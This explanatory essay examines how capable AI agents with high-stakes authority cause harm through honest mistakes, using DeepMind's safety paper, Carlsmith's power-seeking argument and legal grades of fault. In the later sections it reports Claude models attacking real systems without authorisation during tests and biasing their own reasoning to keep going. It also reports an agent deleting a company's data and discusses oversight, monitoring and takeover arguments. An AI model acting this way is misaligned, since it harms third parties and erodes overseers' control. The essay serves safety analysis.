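# Honest mistakes by capable AI agents given high-stakes authority

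## AI agents, authority and severe harm

An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or moving money. An agent that is trying to do exactly what people asked can still do great harm if it misjudges the situation and has the means to act on its misjudgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which lays out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent the gravest harms from advanced AI, gives a simple example. An agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, the line burns out, and people lose power.

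The agent was presumably trying to keep electricity flowing, an aim nobody would want to change. It went wrong because it believed a worn line was sound. A human controller with the same gap in the records might well have done the same thing. An honest mistake, in this sense, is a harmful action that an agent takes in pursuit of the goal people gave it, without foreseeing the harm.

No utility is known to have handed its grid to an agent in this way, but some already use AI for related work. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, limit wider use. One expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson,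 2026) described the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which funds AI tools more directly involved in running the grid. These tools manage grid operations and support operators in real time, though supporting an operator involves less authority than running the grid. Errors in maintenance planning could still affect grid operations. If one system ranks a line too low on the maintenance list, a second system that routes power may treat the line as healthy.

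### What people let agents do

If the same system had been a chatbot, its misjudgement would have produced bad advice, which an engineer might have caught. The difference is authority, meaning what an agent is able and permitted to do without further approval. An agent may be able to do more than it is permitted to do, for example if it finds a password nobody meant it to use. The damage it can cause depends on what it is able to do, whether or not it has permission.

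Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents work from vague and incomplete instructions, which gives them more discretion over how to carry out a task. For example, someone who tells an agent to keep the grid stable also lets it decide whatever the instruction leaves open, including how heavily to load an old power line.

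Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some figures on how much authority people give AI agents. The company, which develops the Claude models, examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that customers' software had made through Anthropic's public interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is much less serious than burning out a transmission line.

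The averages are reassuring, but less so for long or difficult work. A rate of 0.8% is one action in 125, and an agent on a long task takes many actions. Anthropic could see the calls only one at a time, so its figures do not show the combined effect of steps that each look harmless. The share of calls with some human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% on the simplest to 67% on highly complex ones.

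People also supervised differently as they gained experience. Newer users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. They had moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong, which is a sensible way to supervise work that can be corrected afterwards.

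These findings describe one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude did the classifying, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The riskier groups of actions included moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory and retrieving patients' medical records. Anthropic could not tell how many of the actions in its sample were simulations.

### From an accident to severe harm

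Shah and colleagues reserve the term severe harm for incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. A disaster that permanently destroyed humanity would clearly count, but any harm that happens regularly would not. A self-driving car crash, for example, does not count because human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. They do not set an exact threshold because they think society should decide it, not Google DeepMind.

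By that standard, the burnt-out line is an ordinary accident, since power cuts are common. A weeks-long blackout across a continent would be much harder to classify.

The threshold changes what a careful developer should do. For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour a strategy of "observe and mitigate", in which developers release the technology in stages, watch what goes wrong, and tighten the safety measures in response. This strategy is unsuitable for severe harm, because waiting for the first case is unacceptable. The researchers compare the problem to one faced by the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Honest mistakes are hard to handle under either strategy. Small ones are plentiful and people can learn from them, but inferring the chance of an enormous mistake from a record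 of small ones requires a further argument.

For a mistake to end in catastrophe, four conditions have to hold together:

- The agent has authority over something dangerous.
- It makes a wrong judgement.
- Its action takes effect before anyone stops it.
- The damage spreads, or nobody can undo it.

An agent can have authority over something dangerous without being formally given it. If control room operators are used to accepting whatever settings an agent recommends, the agent in effect controls those settings. Tomašev and colleagues use "criticality" to mean the importance of a task and the severity of the consequences if it fails, and they treat it as separate from complexity. A very simple action, such as opening the wrong valve, can be highly critical.

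An agent can also reach a wrong judgement without reasoning poorly. The grid agent may have reasoned well from a record that was missing one entry. Information can also become outdated. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate on AI in the systems that manage essential public services, warns that models of a physical process may drift over time. An agent that relied on such a model could keep making decisions for a plant that had since changed.

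The same guidance lists the bypassing of safety processes as a risk. This can make it harder to stop an action in time, as can the agent's speed and having fewer people watching. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, notes that agents could compound existing reliability problems because their greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. An honest mistake is also hard to catch because the agent expects its action to turn out well. It therefore has no reason to raise an alarm, and its account of what it is doing will sound sensible to anyone missing the same information.

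Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, which is irreversible, and give executing a financial trade and deleting a database as other irreversible acts. An irreversible act is catastrophic only if the damage is also large, either from the outset or because it spreads. Very few sent emails, for example, do serious harm. Damage could spread through chains of agents. If one agent passes a task to a second, the second passes it to a third, and each complies with any request that breaks no hard rule, a slight misunderstanding at the top can pass down the whole chain unquestioned.

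DeepMind's example meets the first three conditions, at least on the scale of a single line. The agent controls dangerous equipment, it is wrong about the line, and nobody intervenes before the line burns out. The event stays small because engineers can replace the line and restore the power. It would become a catastrophe only if the failure spread well beyond that line or destroyed something that nobody could replace in time.

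### Where honest mistakes leave the argument about power-seeking

A better-known worry about AI catastrophe concerns systems that work against people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave it an influential form while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. An existential catastrophe, in his usage, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He argues for one by 2070 in six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

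1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of objectives.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems of this kind are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until it has disempowered the whole of humanity.
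6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith first estimated a chance of about 5% that all six premises are true, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He suggests over a trillion dollars of damage as a rough threshold for "high-impact" in the fourth premise.

A catastrophe from an honest mistake requires something like the first two premises, since there must be capable agents and people with reasons to use them. The third premise does not cover it, because there the argument turns to misaligned systems. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. He contrasts this with an AI system that trades shares for its owner and loses money because it wrongly predicted a price movement. The owner did not intend the loss, but the system was trying to do what the owner wanted, so its behaviour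 was not misaligned. The same is true of the grid agent. The fourth premise does not apply to it either, because it has no faulty objective that would give it a reason to seek power.

Carlsmith also gives a power grid example. His system is supposed to send electricity to two towns, but a problem with its objectives leads it to supply only one of them in certain storms. Customers could not tell this blackout from the one in DeepMind's example, but the maintenance record that DeepMind's agent needed would not fix Carlsmith's system, which needs different objectives. Carlsmith still does not consider this misaligned system a threat to the entire future, because it does not try to gain or keep power.

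This is Carlsmith's general reason for concentrating on power-seeking. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown may be terrible, but it is passive, so it does not resist cleanup. An AI system that seeks no power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not resist attempts to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

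The argument is serious and applies fully to honest mistakes, but it depends on how much power the system already has and on there being time to correct it. An agent doesn't need to seek power that people have already given it, and its willingness to be switched off is little help after an irreversible action. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that any system, however well aligned, would make a catastrophic mistake in some circumstances, but he does not say how likely those circumstances are to arise. His threshold for harm is also higher than DeepMind's, because an incident could significantly harm humanity and still leave its long-term potential intact.

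Doubts about the power-seeking argument do not carry over to honest mistakes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) restates the six premises and challenges the support for the third and fourth, the idea that power helps with almost any goal and that agents with many different goals will therefore pursue it. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of this idea fall well short of showing that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Someone could accept this and still worry about the grid agent, whose only goal was a working grid.

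### DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues make room for both kinds of worry. They sort the risks of AI into four areas, chiefly according to who, if anyone, means harm:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without realising that it will.
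- **Structural risks:** harm comes out of the dealings of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any single one of them would not have prevented it.

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, calls the third area "accidents". The paper itself concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It excludes structural risks because they often need their own solutions, and it excludes mistakes on the view that ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them much less likely.

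Shah and colleagues defined the areas to group risks that call for similar remedies, and they say many real cases will be mixtures. A blackout might begin because one agent didn't know a line was worn, then grow because agents at several other companies rerouted power at the same moment, each acting sensibly on its own. That would be partly a mistake and partly a structural risk, and a better maintenance record would have addressed only the mistake.

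## How honest mistakes differ from misalignment and recklessness

Shah and colleagues count a harmful output as a mistake if it meets three conditions:

- The AI system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm that the developer did not intend.
- The user did not ask for the harm or intend it, which would make it misuse.
- The system produced the harm in a fairly short sequence of outputs. Harm that builds up over a long period is a structural risk.

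The length limit reflects whether people have time to react. During a short sequence, the society around the AI system stays roughly the same, whereas structural risks develop slowly enough that people could in principle counteract them. An agent that burns out a power line in one afternoon has made a mistake. If utilities spent ten years handing control to such agents, until no engineer could run the grid by hand, the harm would be structural. The researchers do not say how short a sequence must be, and agents can already work alone for a long time. In some 2026 incidents that Anthropic investigated, single runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

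The condition about knowledge is harder to apply, because it is not obvious what it means for an AI system to know something.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

Shah and colleagues define knowledge through the reasons for a harmful output. A reason is intrinsic if the AI system could in principle predict it, so it must be present somewhere in the system or in the process that trained it. The system need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe to detect it. A probe is a small model that reads information from the system's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works). A reason is extrinsic if it lies in the outside world and nobody told the system about it. Harm is misalignment if it comes from intrinsic reasons the designers would not endorse, and it is generally a mistake if the reason was extrinsic.

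Suppose an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake, because the system had no information about the funeral for a probe to find. The same reasoning applies to much larger harms. Suppose someone asks an AI system to design a new compound, and the compound turns out to be unexpectedly destructive, like ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's fiction that freezes any water it touches. The harm would come from a chemical property that the system had not foreseen.

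Another of the paper's examples is harder to classify. AI systems have taken sarcastic posts for serious advice, in one case suggesting that glue be added to pizza to make the cheese stick. No one had withheld information from the system, which had the text but failed to recognise the sarcasm. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake, and by their own test that is right if nothing inside the system represented the text as sarcastic. If a probe of the system's internals could have detected that the text was a joke, and the system passed it on as advice anyway, the same answer would be misalignment. A user could not tell from the answer whether it was a mistake or misalignment.

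### Recklessness and negligence

Criminal law distinguishes states of mind more finely. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a template for US states, has four grades of fault. A person causes a result purposely if they consciously aim to cause it, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. For recklessness and negligence, the conduct must also fall far below what the law expects of a person in that situation.

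Taking a risk is not reckless in itself. A surgeon may operate knowing the patient could die, because the operation is worth the risk. A grid agent might similarly accept a small chance of burning out a line to keep power flowing to a hospital.

The legal grades of culpability help clarify what the grid agent was aware of when it overloaded the line.

| What the agent was aware of | Legal grade | What the grid agent did | Area in DeepMind's scheme |
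|---|---|---|---|
| That harm was practically certain | Knowing | Read that the line would fail under the load, and overloaded it | Misalignment |
| A substantial and unjustified risk of harm | Reckless | Read that the line was overdue for maintenance, and overloaded it anyway | No separate place, but probably misalignment |
| No risk, though it should have been aware of one | Negligent, if the lapse was gross | Never opened the maintenance log | Mistake, or misalignment if the cause lay in training |
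| No risk, and it could not have been aware of one | None | Read the log, but the entry was missing | Mistake |

An agent can make an honest mistake because it never opened a log or because the log was incomplete. The first agent needs better habits, and the second needs better records. Commenting on John Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), which DeepMind's paper cites on side effects an AI system does not know about, leogao similarly distinguished harm that a system intends, harm that it foresees but does not care about, and harm that it fails to foresee. Some unforeseen harm comes from negligence. Some would happen even if the system tried its hardest to avoid it, and leogao considered that kind mostly outside the problem of alignment.

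DeepMind's scheme has no separate category for recklessness. Under the intrinsic test, a reckless agent is misaligned, even though it knows only that harm is possible and not that it will follow. Its awareness of the risk and its willingness to go ahead are both inside the system, where a probe might find them, and its designers would not endorse them. Treating the agent as misaligned also points to the right remedy, because more information would not correct an agent that has already read the warning. If the people in charge had accepted the risk, for example by telling the agent to run lines close to their limits, a burnt-out line would be a result of their policy rather than misalignment.

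Other schemes do include this kind of fault. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveys earlier ways of classifying AI risks, including one based on accountability that lists "willful indifference" as a separate type. Chin also treats intent and competence as separate dimensions. Unintended harm can come from a system that fails at a task people want done or from one that competently does something they don't want.

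### Does a flaw in training count as knowledge?

Shah and colleagues describe their notion of knowledge as expansive, comparing it to counting a person's unconscious biases as things the person knows. On this view, a loan-scoring system is misaligned if part of the model gives lower scores to applicants from a minority group, even though the system has no aim of harming them.

Overconfidence is hard to classify as either an honest mistake or misalignment. Suppose the maintenance records support an 80% chance that a line is sound, but the grid agent treats the chance as 99% because its training rewarded guessing over admitting doubt. It loads the line heavily, and the line burns out. The overconfidence has a cause in training of the kind that Shah and colleagues call an incorrect input. The failure may therefore count as misalignment, although the agent was trying to keep the power on and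 did not expect the line to fail.

The same argument applies to many other errors. An agent may fail to open a log because its training never taught it to look, and a system may miss sarcasm because it saw too few examples. If every such cause counts as knowledge, nearly all avoidable ignorance becomes misalignment, and the only mistakes left are those in which the environment did not provide a fact the agent needed. Shah and colleagues do not seem to want this result, since they also write that mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information, and a lack of capability is a property of the AI system itself.

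They have good reasons for a broad definition, though. Their proposed remedy for misalignment is informed oversight, in which an overseer learns everything the system knew when it produced an output and then judges whether to endorse it, so it makes sense to include anything the overseer could find by examining the system and its training. To identify a mistake, the overseer also has to look at the setting, because examining the joke-telling system would not reveal the funeral.

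A broad definition also covers systems that training has made unaware of their own wrongdoing. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system whose training rewards it for making money on the stock market and penalises it only when someone catches it trading on inside information. Training may then select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets what it did. Anyone who judged this system by its sincere beliefs would excuse it.

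### The case for a narrower reading

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant may still buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect. Teaching it more about the world would make it a better assistant but no more aligned. Christiano accepts that a broader definition is defensible, but prefers the narrow one because the broader one includes problems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

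The same idea could apply to knowledge. On this narrower reading, an agent knew about a harm only if its reasoning or internal activations represented the harm as likely when it acted. Researchers could still use probes to look for knowledge that the agent did not express. If training caused the agent's ignorance, the agent would still not have known about the harm. The overconfident grid agent would therefore have made an honest mistake, though its developers would still need to correct the training that caused it.

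The dishonest trader may still be liable on this reading. The *Model Penal Code* generally does not require offenders to know that their conduct is an offence, so a trader who knowingly uses inside information cannot use a belief that this is acceptable as a defence. Mistaken beliefs about facts carry more weight under the Code. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Under this rule, an AI agent that strongly suspected a line was worn and avoided checking would count as knowing that it was worn. An agent that sincerely believed the line was sound would not, though it might still be negligent.

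*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives another reason to define misalignment narrowly. If people treat harmful outcomes as evidence of misalignment, the term becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that nobody can test independently. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. The paper compares the error to judging negligence in hindsight, when the legal test is what someone could have known at the time. Under DeepMind's definition, the outcome alone does not establish misalignment. But almost any error by a trained system has some cause in its training, so an investigator who starts from the harm and works backwards will usually find one.

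The main weakness of the narrow reading is that motives and beliefs are hard to identify in a machine. Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise" for this reason. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that fitness motivates them.

The narrow reading seems better for describing what went wrong, though the broad one may be more useful to someone designing oversight. The choice also affects which failures DeepMind sets aside as mistakes. A disaster caused by learned overconfidence could be misalignment on the broad reading, and the paper addresses misalignment at length. On the narrow reading it would be a mistake, so the paper's claim that severe harm from mistakes is relatively unlikely would have to hold for such disasters too.

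### Finding out what an agent knew

Researchers already use narrower criteria than DeepMind's. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a test in which a model can block a person's rescue by submitting an override code. Under the grading instructions, an AI grader should mark this as harmful if the model understands what the code does and uses it anyway. It should not do so if the model misunderstood the code and was trying to save the person, because "a misunderstanding that leads to death is tragic but not murderous."

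*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) applies a similar distinction to agents that operate computers. The researchers read an agent's written reasoning to see whether the agent intended the harm. If it was pursuing a harmless goal and went wrong because of limited ability, they call this a "general mistake". They separate out these cases because they are looking for safety problems that better capabilities alone will not fix.

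Both methods depend heavily on what the model writes, which can be misleading. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. If they really believed this, they had attacked real targets by mistake.

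After further investigation, the company concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. It identified "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could lead to harm. This definition of recklessness is looser than the legal one, which requires awareness of the risk. The models had pursued only the exercises that people gave them, so an error made while pursuing an assigned goal is not necessarily honest.

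Changing the information a model sees can help distinguish an honest mistake from recklessness. An honest mistake should disappear once the agent has the fact it was missing. For example, a grid agent that sees the correct maintenance record should reroute power, whereas a reckless one may carry on. Anthropic's researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points midway through its incident, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

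The researchers also showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time and without the earlier context, to separate copies of the same model. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This test resembles the legal question of what a reasonable person would have noticed, with a fresh copy of the model in that person's place. Even if Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that belief could still be unreasonable. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a belief is reasonable only if the person was neither reckless nor negligent in holding it.

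The other two models Anthropic studied in depth are closer to the boundary. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It almost never questioned this assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Anthropic calls its conduct reckless, but if the model never considered that it might be wrong, its conduct would legally count as negligence. The agent that deleted data belonging to the software company PocketOS is a similar borderline case, since it acted on a guess it could have checked.

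An internal research model came closest to an honest mistake. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack as soon as it realised the truth. Even so, Anthropic judged that the model had read the evidence in a way that favoured continuing, and in most of the re-runs it kept attacking.

### Earlier ways of dividing the risks

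In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the older term "accident" for unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of AI systems. They traced accidents to three sources. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, such as rewarding a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, which it can achieve by disabling its vision. The designer may have a good way to judge the system's behaviour but find it too expensive to use often. Or the objective may be correct, but the system may act badly because its beliefs are wrong, as when a robot trained in an office uses dangerous cleaning methods on a factory floor.

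Bad beliefs that come from poor training data are close to honest mistakes. Amodei and colleagues treat them separately from faulty objectives, but DeepMind defines knowledge so broadly that much of this distinction disappears.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analysts had concentrated on accidents and misuse and neglected the conditions that make both more likely. Their example was a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The main cause was this decision, which the engineers made because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its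 competitors.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected to classifying every existential risk from AI as either an accident or misuse. He thought the word "accident" suggests that no one could have predicted the harm, which excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger. "Misuse" suggests someone who meant harm. He expected most of the danger to come from people who accept some risk to others for their own benefit.

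Several AI researchers disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, who was later lead author on DeepMind's paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes said that some term was needed to tell the public that an AI catastrophe could happen without anyone wanting it, though he agreed that "accident" and "misuse" do not cover every case. Evan Murphy suggested "recklessness" as a replacement, but Rob Bensinger doubted that it would help, because researchers who did not feel reckless would assume that the warning was not about them.

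Sebastian Farquhar, who later worked on the DeepMind paper, read Krueger as describing negligent but unintended harm, which would fall between accident and misuse. In such cases the people involved are negligent, though the machine may have made an honest mistake. The grid agent could not have known about an entry missing from its log, but a utility that gave it control of the lines, knowing that the log was incomplete, could have foreseen the result.

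## Google DeepMind's argument that severe harm from mistakes is unlikely

Shah and colleagues give their reasons for setting mistakes aside in a few scattered paragraphs. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

1. Severe harm is a very high bar, and there are few settings in which a small number of actions could cause it without an adversary.
2. Where adversaries are a threat, people build defences to withstand deliberate attack, and these should also stop accidents.
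3. Where accidents are the main concern, as in industrial safety, safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
4. The same practices should work about as well against AI mistakes, as long as people keep applying them.
5. Mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information, so more capable AI systems will make fewer of them.

Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that severe harm from AI mistakes is significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They allow two exceptions: an AI system doing new research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and competition might push armed forces to use AI despite extreme stakes. For developers who need more assurance, the researchers recommend keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions with a separate system and deploying it in stages.

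The conclusion is a comparison, so it could be true even if mistakes were quite dangerous. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at more than 10%. If that is right and mistakes are ten times less likely to cause one, the chance from mistakes is still about 1%.

### Defences against deliberate attack

The idea behind the premise about adversaries is sound. Suppose a bank has designed its payment system to withstand a thief who can make any transfer that an employee can make. An agent with the same access could not do more harm by mistake than the thief could do on purpose, because the thief could make any transfer that the agent could.

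This works only if the defence covers someone with the agent's level of access. Firewalls and passwords keep outsiders out, but an agent already has access through credentials its owner gave it. Rules that guard against dishonest employees, such as requiring a second person to approve a large payment, apply to agents much better. DeepMind's plan for misaligned AI similarly treats the AI system as an untrusted insider and relies on access controls and monitoring, so a company that followed the plan would also gain some protection against honest mistakes.

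Deterrence does not prevent mistakes. Shah and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that society prevents deliberate severe harm partly by making it impossible and partly by making it unappealing, for example through the threat of prison. That threat cannot deter an agent that does not know it is about to cause harm. Some dangerous places may have escaped attack mainly because few people want to attack them, so their record is poor evidence that they would withstand a mistake.

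Many agents also work with few defences of any kind. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, about a fifth came from agents with no apparent safeguard. Most of these agents probably could not have caused severe harm by mistake. If so, the risk is low because dangerous settings are rare, as the argument assumes, rather than because of defences. It will stay low only as long as people keep poorly guarded agents out of those settings.

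### The record of human mistakes

Aviation and nuclear power are good evidence for relying on safety engineering. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe some of their standards in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The US aviation regulator has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and the nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. To certify a system, engineers must show that it behaves consistently, degrades predictably under stress and limits the damage when it fails.

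Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of severe harm from human mistakes partly reflects their high bar for what counts as severe. A plane crash does not meet it, so safety engineers could have failed quite often without any failure counting as severe harm. This makes it hard to tell how much their safeguards helped. Human operators may never have controlled enough at once to do that much damage, in which case the lack of severe harm so far is weak evidence about AI agents that control more.

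People also make mistakes slowly and separately. An operator who misreads a gauge affects one plant, often with colleagues nearby, and operators elsewhere are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Copies of a single AI agent could run a hundred plants and act on the same wrong belief within seconds. Shah and colleagues observe in a footnote that merely automating human abilities and running them at much larger scales and speeds could produce results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. Their point is about capabilities, but errors would scale up in the same way.

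Certification can keep unreliable AI agents out of high-stakes roles, but only where a regulator has the power to refuse them. US regulators require flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same input in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Agents like these would presumably fail certification, so they would never fly a plane. But most of the businesses now adopting agents face no comparable rules.

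*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is more cautious about how much the old methods can do. It applies lessons to AI from Nancy Leveson, the engineer Shah and colleagues cite on industrial safety, but offers her methods as a starting point, not a comprehensive fix.

### Support from "AI as Normal Technology"

DeepMind's researchers have independent support from two Princeton computer scientists who disagree with them about much else. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that organisations and regulators limit how fast it spreads. They say adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do. They favour familiar controls such as fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and the principle of least privilege, which gives a system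 only the access it needs.

A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. It also argues that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If that is true of misaligned systems, an agent that makes only honest mistakes should be even easier to control, since it has no reason to evade its controls.

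Companies may also have good reasons to be careful. Narayanan gives the example of cars. For several decades, people held drivers responsible for safety, and manufacturers did not treat it as their concern. Once the public began to blame manufacturers for accidents, poorly engineered cars became bad for business.

Kolt (2024), writing in a law review, doubts that market forces will deal with society-wide harms, because the organisations building AI do not bear the cost of them. A carmaker can compensate crash victims, but no company could pay for a disaster that significantly harmed humanity, so even a company that weighed its own losses carefully would spend too little on preventing one. However, Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to build resilience, meaning the ability to adapt quickly to harms that nobody foresaw, rather than leave everything to the market.

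DeepMind can use only part of this support. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff, and slow adoption gives their controls time to work. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks by 2030, and that automated research could then speed up progress until people have very little time to react. On those assumptions, nobody can count on decades of gradual adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields and that reliability lags behind capability, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact.

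Narayanan and Kapoor also worked on the reliability study with Rabanser. Its results fit their view that cautious industries will wait before adopting AI, but are worrying for any industry that does not wait.

### How AI mistakes differ from human ones

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) challenge the premise that existing practices will carry over to AI. Many of those practices are designed around the ways people make mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because people slip up when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none is left inside a patient. Human errors tend to cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, and people often warn of them. For example, someone who struggles with calculus is likely to say so.

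Schneier and Sanders argue that large language models' mistakes are scattered across all subjects, and that the models are as confident when wrong as when right. A model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to make a calculus mistake. A supervisor who checked only the difficult cases would miss many of these errors, and one who relied on the model to express doubt might miss them too.

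Schneier and Sanders think existing safeguards have some use. Some AI errors resemble human ones. For example, small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, just as they alter people's responses to opinion polls. Making a model double-check its work can help, and it can be asked the same question many times in slightly different forms, which people would not tolerate. Their account of how errors are distributed dates from January 2025 and may not hold for newer models.

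A defender of DeepMind's premise could reply that engineers can contain an error without understanding it. A relay that cuts the current when a power line overheats works equally well whether a tired operator or an overconfident AI system caused the overload. This is a good answer for any hazard that someone foresaw and could turn into a fixed limit, but it is less convincing for judgements that have no such limit, such as whether a new compound is safe to make. The stranger an error is, the less likely anyone is to have installed a safeguard against it.

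### Errors that many systems share

AI models share many of their errors, so asking several models and taking the majority answer removes fewer errors than it would if they were purely random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer and for models that were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

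Using a checker from a different model family may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, with pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models. When they used probes to read each model's verdict, both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time if they came from the same family and 8.9% if they came from different families. With another type of probe, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

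These studies tested answers to fixed questions and claims, which is quite different from running equipment as an agent. But many models can make the same error, even one that looks random to a person, so a utility that buys a second AI system to check the first should not assume that the two will fail independently.

Shah and colleagues cite self-driving cars as an example of careful deployment in stages, but the cars' record provides evidence both for and against their argument. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Waymo's driverless cars have the best safety results so far, but in June 2026 the company recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving after several cars malfunctioned. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes another fault the cars shared, which could make a Waymo car slow down or stop for a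 school bus and then drive past it while children might be crossing. Waymo issued a recall, but officials in Austin reported further incidents after a software update.

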